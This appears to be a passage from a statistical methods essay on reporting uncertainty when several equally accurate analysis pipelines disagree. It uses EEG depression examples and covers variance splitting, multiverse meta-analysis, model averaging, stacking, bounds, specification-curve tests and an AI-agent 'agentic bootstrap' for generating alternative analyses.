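Zhan and colleagues propose stability as a better criterion than predictive performance, because scores barely constrain the choice of pipeline. They would judge pipelines by whether their scientific conclusions hold across admissible reprocessing and across datasets. This has the advantage of evaluating the conclusion that the study is about, and it can expose a finding that depends on one hospital's equipment or one group of patients. The result can be a set of pipelines rather than a single winner, with a record of which conclusions were stable and what uncertainty remains.

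Unlike the other two rules, this one brings in new observations, but the rival accounts may not differ on the new datasets. In the running example, every large sample from the same population gives a slope of 0.5 for $X_2$, although its true effect in the original chain is zero. The rule can even favour an artefact over a real effect. Suppose depression changes a brain signal by 0.2 units in one clinic and by 0.6 in another, where patients are more severely ill. Suppose also that jaw muscle tension adds 0.5 units to patients' recordings in both clinics. The pipeline that picks up jaw tension then gives the more stable result. Zhan and colleagues also required significance in their EEG audit, but that requirement would not exclude the artefact.

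Paul found in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that rankings of methods hardly changed across 264,761 reworded questions (Kendall's $\tau$ above 0.9). Yet scores fell from 93.9% on a coding benchmark to 77.8% on its successor, which had a different structure. The stable rankings on reworded questions did not show how well the methods would do on new kinds of problem.

Stability across datasets becomes strong evidence when the datasets differ in the suspected artefact but not in the target. A decoder that relied on eye movements in the visual search experiment could also succeed in many similar experiments, but it should fail when participants keep their eyes on the centre of the screen.

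## How should the remaining disagreement enter the reported uncertainty?

Researchers often have to report a result before anyone can separate the tied pipelines. Most use selection, which means choosing one pipeline and reporting its estimate with the usual confidence interval. The alternative is propagation, which carries the disagreement among admissible pipelines into the reported uncertainty. Zhan and colleagues object to selection because it hides the variation among defensible pipelines, so readers can't see how much a claim depends on the choice of pipeline.

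Suppose researchers record EEG from 400 people, half of whom have depression. They want to know how much stronger a certain connection is in the patients, in standard deviations. Four admissible pipelines lead to equally accurate classifiers but give different estimates of this difference, each with a standard error of 0.10:

| Pipeline | Reference | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Average of all electrodes | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
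| B | Average of all electrodes | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| C | Electrode at the crown | −0.10 | −0.30 to 0.10 |
| D | Electrode at the crown | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |

If pipeline A's score is trivially higher than the others, selecting the top-scoring pipeline gives 0.40 ± 0.20. Two other summaries use all four results. An equal-weight mixture treats each estimate as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, then averages the four curves. The union of the intervals contains every value that lies in at least one interval.

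| Summary | Result | With 100 times as many people | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected pipeline | 0.40 ± 0.20 | 0.40 ± 0.02 | How precisely do the data determine pipeline A's result? |
| Equal-weight mixture | Mean 0.175, standard deviation 0.23 | Mean 0.175, standard deviation 0.21 | What should someone believe who thinks one pipeline is right and each is equally likely to be? |
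| Union of intervals | −0.30 to 0.60 | Four short intervals between −0.12 and 0.42 | Which values remain possible if any of the four could be right? |

The third column assumes that the estimates stay the same as the sample grows. The selected interval then shrinks towards a single value, while the other two summaries still show the disagreement. All four pipelines would also rule out the mixture's mean, 0.175, so it is a poor best guess. The mixture is more useful for other questions, such as whether the difference is positive, which has a 71% probability under the mixture with 400 people.

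### What selection leaves out

The 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.60 allows for sampling noise but assumes that pipeline A is right. Under a mixture that gives each pipeline an equal chance of being right, the interval has only a 48% chance of containing the true difference.

Using the same data to choose the pipeline and estimate the effect makes this worse. In a regression with one standardised predictor, $R^2$ is the square of the slope, so the pipeline with the highest $R^2$ also has the largest estimated effect. Suppose the true effect is zero and four pipelines have independent errors. Each has a 5% chance of a significant result, but the chosen one has a 19% chance ($1 - 0.95^4$). Pipelines that share data usually have correlated errors, which reduces the inflation, but large multiverses contain far more than four pipelines. The problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test,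 because a p-value can be invalid if the researcher chose the test after looking at the data, as Balaji and colleagues explain.

Researchers can avoid this second problem by choosing the pipeline on half of the participants and estimating the effect on the rest, though the standard error then rises to about 0.14. For analyses that researchers did not specify in advance, *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) instead constructs confidence intervals with the right coverage across the datasets that would have led the researcher to the same analysis. But both methods give a valid interval for the quantity that the chosen pipeline estimates, so they would correct the interval around pipeline A's estimate without addressing the disagreement with pipeline C.

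### Splitting the variance

To see how much of the uncertainty comes from each source, let pipeline $k$ have weight $w_k$, estimate $m_k$ and standard error $s_k$, and let $\bar m$ be the weighted mean of the estimates. For a value $\theta$ from pipeline $k$'s bell curve,

$$\theta - \bar m = (\theta - m_k) + (m_k - \bar m).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the total variance. The product of the two terms drops out because $\theta - m_k$ averages zero within each pipeline, which leaves

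$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k s_k^2}_{\text{within pipelines}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (m_k - \bar m)^2}_{\text{between pipelines}}.$$

In the example, the within-pipeline variance is 0.010 and the between-pipeline variance is 0.043. They add up to 0.053, which gives the standard deviation of 0.23. The choice of pipeline accounts for 81% of the total variance, and the ordinary standard error reflects only the other 19%. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) uses the term "model standard deviation" for the square root of the variance between specifications, which is 0.21 here.

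The same method can split the between-pipeline variance further. Pipelines A and B average 0.375, and C and D average −0.025. The difference between these two averages contributes 0.040 of the 0.043, so the choice of reference explains 93% of the disagreement. The researchers can use this result to decide which choice to investigate next.

Some of the disagreement between estimates may be sampling noise. If two pipelines' errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference between their estimates is $0.10\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The gap of 0.30 between pipelines B and D is 2.1 standard errors if the errors are independent, but 6.7 if $\rho = 0.9$. Researchers can estimate $\rho$ by resampling the participants many times and running every pipeline on each resample. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) makes the related criticism that summarising each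 specification separately discards the dependence between them.

### Four analyses are not four studies

When four independent studies each have a standard error of 0.10, their average has a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{4} = 0.05$. The errors are unrelated and partly cancel. Four pipelines run on the same people share most of their errors. If every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average of $K$ estimates is

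$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, it is 0.096 for four pipelines and never falls below 0.095, however many the researchers add. If the pipelines are identical, it stays at 0.10.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, adapt the usual method for combining studies to this situation. They assume that the sampling errors are fully shared, so the data count only once. If the analyses have equal standard errors $s$, and the effects they estimate vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the standard error of the average is approximately

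$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{K}}.$$

Adding analyses shrinks the second term because it gives a more precise estimate of the average over all the analyses researchers might have run. The first term stays the same because the study has no new participants. In the four-pipeline example, the usual estimate of $\tau$ is 0.22 and the pooled result is 0.175 ± 0.29. This interval is narrower than the mixture because it is for the average result over a population of similar pipelines, not the result of whichever pipeline is right.

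Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed three published projects to show how much the correction matters. For the study of red cards in soccer, an ordinary meta-analysis gives an odds ratio of 1.27 (interval 1.20 to 1.35). Their method gives 1.24 (interval 1.11 to 1.39), so the conclusion still holds, but the estimate is less precise.

In a study of marital status and heart disease, the correction reversed the conclusion. In an ordinary Bayesian meta-analysis, the data were about 120,000 times more probable if married and unmarried people differ in risk than if they don't. With the correction, the data were seven times more probable if there is no difference.

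The third project measured the link between teenagers' technology use and well-being using 1,667 specifications. The ordinary interval for the standardised effect was −0.011 to −0.009, which looks like a very precise estimate of a negative effect, but the corrected interval was −0.03 to 0.01.

The method is valid only if all the analyses estimate the same quantity. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that separate clusters of estimates may be a sign that the analyses don't. The four EEG estimates form one cluster near 0.4 and another near zero, so the researchers should check whether analyses using the two references estimate the same quantity before pooling the results.

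### Where the weights come from

An average over pipelines needs weights. For a finite list of pipelines, the formula that Zhan and colleagues propose becomes

$$P(\psi \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\,P(\psi \mid z_k),$$

where $\psi$ is the target, $x$ the raw data and $z_k$ the output of pipeline $k$. For each pipeline, a researcher works out what the processed data imply about the target, then averages the answers with the weights $w_k$. With four equally weighted pipelines, this is the mixture in the example.

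The weights are a prior: the researcher sets them before seeing the data, and the formula doesn't update them. If A and B have weights of 40% each and C and D have 10% each, the mean is 0.295 and the probability of a positive difference is 88%. Reversing the weights lowers the mean to 0.055 and the probability to 54%. Equal weights are also a choice, and under them, adding a near-copy of A would raise the mean from 0.175 to 0.22.

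It would be better if the data could set the weights. Bayesian model averaging does this for models of the same data $y$. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the standard formulas:

$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_k p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\,p(M_k \mid y), \qquad p(M_k \mid y) \propto p(y \mid M_k)\,p(M_k).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the quantity of interest. A model gains weight if its marginal likelihood, the probability it assigned to the observed data, is high. *BayesBlend* (2024) calls this a "re-allocation of credibility" across models.

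The method does not carry over directly to pipelines, because each pipeline produces different processed data. Suppose one pipeline outputs a signal in microvolts and another outputs the same signal in millivolts. The second pipeline's values are 1,000 times smaller, so their probability density is 1,000 times higher. With 100 measurements, its likelihood is $10^{300}$ times higher. Researchers can correct for a change of units because it loses no information, but the same kind of correction doesn't work for a step that deletes noisy segments, because the likelihood then covers only the data that remain. Researchers can make the likelihoods comparable by rewriting each pipeline as a model of the same raw voltages, including those from eye movements and muscle activity that the pipeline would normally filter out.

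Likelihoods are also comparable when every pipeline predicts the same unaltered outcome, such as a diagnosis. But they are then just another predictive score, and when pipelines tie on it, chance can make the evidence for one of them look strong. In the running example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, suppose one model predicts $Y$ from $X_1$ and the other from $X_2$, both with the correct slope and noise. Their log likelihoods are equal on average, but the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of $0.87\sqrt{n}$ across samples of $n$ patients. If the two models start with equal weights, the odds favour one of them by more than 100 to 1 in about 60% of samples of 100 patients, and in 96% of samples of 10,000. Bayesian model averaging would then amount to selecting one of the models at random.

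Yao and colleagues recommend Bayesian model averaging only when one of the candidate models is true. Even then, the weights are sensitive to the prior chosen for each model's parameters. If an estimate is likely to be between −1 and 1, priors with scales of 10 and 1,000 are both essentially flat in that range, but changing from the first to the second divides the model's weight by roughly 100.

Their preferred alternative, stacking, chooses the combination of models that best predicts cases left out of the fitting. In one simulation, the true distribution was centred at 3.4 and the candidates at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, Bayesian model averaging converged on the candidate at 3, while stacking kept a combination of candidates that predicted better. Adding copies of a candidate distorted the Bayesian weights but not the stacked prediction.

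Stacking weights depend only on predictions, so stacking does not solve the problem of tied pipelines. In the running example, it gives the $X_1$ and $X_2$ pipelines half the weight each, and the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.75. The weights are the same in the original and reversed chains, although $X_2$ has a different effect in each.

The weights may not even be unique. If only the average prediction matters in Yao and colleagues' simulation, weights of 60% and 40% on the candidates at 3 and 4 give 3.4, but so do weights of 52% and 48% on the candidates at 1 and 6. Similarly, if pipelines A and C made identical predictions, stacking would provide no basis for preferring an effect of 0.40 to one of −0.10.

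### Reporting bounds instead

Manski's partial-identification approach avoids weights by reporting every value of the target that the data and assumptions allow. If one of the four pipelines is right and the researchers cannot tell which, the estimated range is −0.10 to 0.40. To include sampling error, they can report the union of the four pipelines' intervals, −0.30 to 0.60. This wider range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true difference if any one of the pipelines is right.

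The range excludes differences above 0.60, which may be enough to reject a theory that predicts a large one, but it does not establish the direction of the difference. McCormick similarly recommends that researchers who cannot identify a single mechanism report which ones remain possible, how this set depends on the assumptions, and what evidence would rule out each one.

A fair objection to bounds is that they may be too wide to act on. Suppose the four estimates were instead the net benefit of a treatment, and ignore sampling error. The treatment could then do anything from 0.10 of harm to 0.40 of good. A doctor who wants the best worst case would withhold it. A doctor who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would give it, because withholding it could forgo a benefit of 0.40, while giving it risks a loss of only 0.10. Bounds can guide a decision only when combined with a decision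 rule, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices. Weighting the pipelines would give a single expected benefit of 0.175, but someone would have to judge how plausible each pipeline is. If that judgement has a good basis, such as measurements of a phantom, leaving it out wastes information.

Bounds are also sensitive to the worst pipeline in the set, because adding a pipeline can widen them but never narrow them. *IPMAN* (2026) describes how Ganslmeier and Vlandas used a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications to argue that findings in political science lack robustness. Auspurg replied that they had overstated the uncertainty because many of the specifications were hard to justify, including some that violated the assumptions of regression. Deciding which pipelines to admit therefore matters even more for bounds than for averages.

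Neither bounds nor averages make sense when pipelines have different targets. The AI agents that studied a stock fund found that trading volume rose by 6.1% a year in dollars and fell by 4.6% a year in shares. The average, a rise of 0.75%, describes neither change. Bounds of −4.6% and 6.1% would present two fairly precise answers as one uncertain answer. Zhan and colleagues conclude that researchers can combine studies only if they agree either on a standard pipeline, which fixes the target, or on a rule for combining results from different pipelines.

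### Testing the whole set at once

Specification-curve inference tests whether the full set of results would be surprising if there were no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues build artificial datasets in which the effect is absent, for example by shuffling the variable of interest among the cases. They run every specification on each artificial dataset and compare the results with the real ones, using summaries such as the median estimate or the number of significant results. Because all the specifications run on the same artificial datasets, the comparison accounts for the correlation among their results.

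In a reanalysis of hurricane names, 37 of the 1,728 specifications were significant in the predicted direction. About 43 would be expected if there were no effect, so the count doesn't support the predicted effect. *Boba* (2020), a software tool for multiverse analysis, plots the real results against results from shuffled data. Once users have seen this comparison, the tool stops them from returning to the earlier views, so they can't adjust the analysis and test again.

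A related method controls the error rate across all specifications. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) extends it to data with repeated or grouped measurements. The method first tests whether the effect is zero in every specification, then tests each one, correcting for the number of tests. In the four-pipeline example, even the simple correction of multiplying each p-value by four gives $p = 0.0003$ for A and 0.002 for B, while C and D are far from significant. The researchers could reject the hypothesis that the difference is zero in all four pipelines, but they still would not know which pipeline is right.

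Other summaries of the same p-values give a very different impression. *IPMAN* mentions averaging p-values across specifications, an idea from the paper that introduced multiverse analysis. Here the average is 0.23, which obscures two strong results and does not indicate the direction of the effect.

These tests account for chance but not for faults the pipelines share. If jaw tension raised the connectivity estimate in every pipeline, shuffling the diagnoses would remove any group difference caused by jaw tension along with any real effect. The unshuffled results would then look unusual compared with the shuffled ones, and the test would reject the hypothesis of no effect even if depression had no effect on the brain.

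### The agentic bootstrap

All these methods need a set of pipelines, and listing one by hand takes time and reflects one team's ideas. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) uses AI agents to generate the set. Its "agentic bootstrap" resamples the analysis while keeping the data fixed, whereas an ordinary bootstrap resamples the data under a fixed analysis.

They used it to study whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, with survey data that many human teams had already analysed. Some agents were told to take the view of a scientist who favours immigration, some were told to take the view of one who opposes it, and some were given no view. Each of the 60 agents ran ten rounds of ten analyses and recorded every result, not just the one it preferred. A separate AI reviewer then removed analyses with major errors, leaving 4,392.

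The middle 95% of the results had a $Z$ (the estimate divided by its standard error) between −5.3, a highly significant negative effect, and 2.9, a significant positive one. On the scale of the effect, this range was 0.040 wide, compared with 0.014 for the average confidence interval of a single analysis. If both distributions were bell-shaped, the choice of analysis would account for nearly 90% of the total variance, similar to the 81% in the four-pipeline example.

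To show how unusual a reported result $t_0$ is, Miao and colleagues define the m-value:

$$m(t_0) = 2\min\big\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\big\},$$

where $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the set. A p-value asks how often new data would give such an extreme result with the same analysis, while an m-value asks how often another analysis would do so with the same data. One human analysis had a $Z$ of −12.2, so its p-value was minute, and an m-value of 0.03. The method needs many analyses, because the smallest non-zero m-value from $K$ of them is $2/K$. With four pipelines, no reported estimate could have one below 0.5.

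Of 897 analyses by 42 human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' set. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that human teams choose from a wider range of methods than the agents do. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. Also, analyses by the same team are not independent evidence.

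The agentic bootstrap costs only about $100 for the whole question, and repeating it with a different company's model gave similar m-values (rank correlation 0.93). Still, the reference set depends on how the researchers instruct the agents. Even after Miao and colleagues removed any real link from the data, the agents' stated views shifted their conclusions, so a different mix of views could give a different interval. Balaji and colleagues point out that the agents varied their analyses along seven dimensions fixed in advance, which can understate the uncertainty. In the less structured experiment by Bertran and colleagues, about a third of the 1,120 recovered choices did not fit a predefined list.

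An m-value is also not the probability that a claim is wrong. Part of the wide range in the agents' results may come from estimating different quantities, because their analyses used different measures of immigration, such as the share of residents born abroad and the yearly inflow, which may affect attitudes differently. An unusual analysis can also be the correct one. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, the correct analyses were far from the median of the full multiverse. A low m-value is grounds for asking why the researchers chose that analysis, but they may have had a good reason.

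### A reporting procedure

The following steps combine these methods, using the four EEG pipelines as the example.

1. **State the target and list the admissible pipelines before seeing their estimates.** Record the reason for each exclusion, and any weights the analysis will use.
2. **Show that the pipelines tie.** Report each score and a confidence interval for the differences, along with the largest difference that would not matter.
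3. **Run every pipeline on the same resamples of the participants.** Report all four estimates, their standard errors and the correlations between their errors.
4. **Separate different targets.** If the two references turn out to measure different quantities, report two results and do not combine them.
5. **Split the variance.** In the example, 81% comes from the choice of pipeline, mostly from the reference.
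6. **Report the range for each unresolved choice.** The union of intervals is 0.15 to 0.60 with the average reference and −0.30 to 0.25 with the crown electrode.
7. **Add an average only if the pipelines have the same target and someone can defend the weights.** Show how the result changes with other reasonable weights, and never divide the standard error by $\sqrt{K}$ as if the pipelines were separate studies.
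8. **Limit the main claim to what holds across the admissible pipelines, and name the evidence that would narrow it.**

In the example, the abstract could read: "Four equally accurate pipelines gave differences from −0.10 to 0.40 standard deviations. Connectivity was higher in patients when we used the average reference, but we found no clear difference when we used the crown electrode. Allowing for sampling error, the results are compatible with differences from −0.30 to 0.60. A recording with a known source would help show which reference is appropriate."
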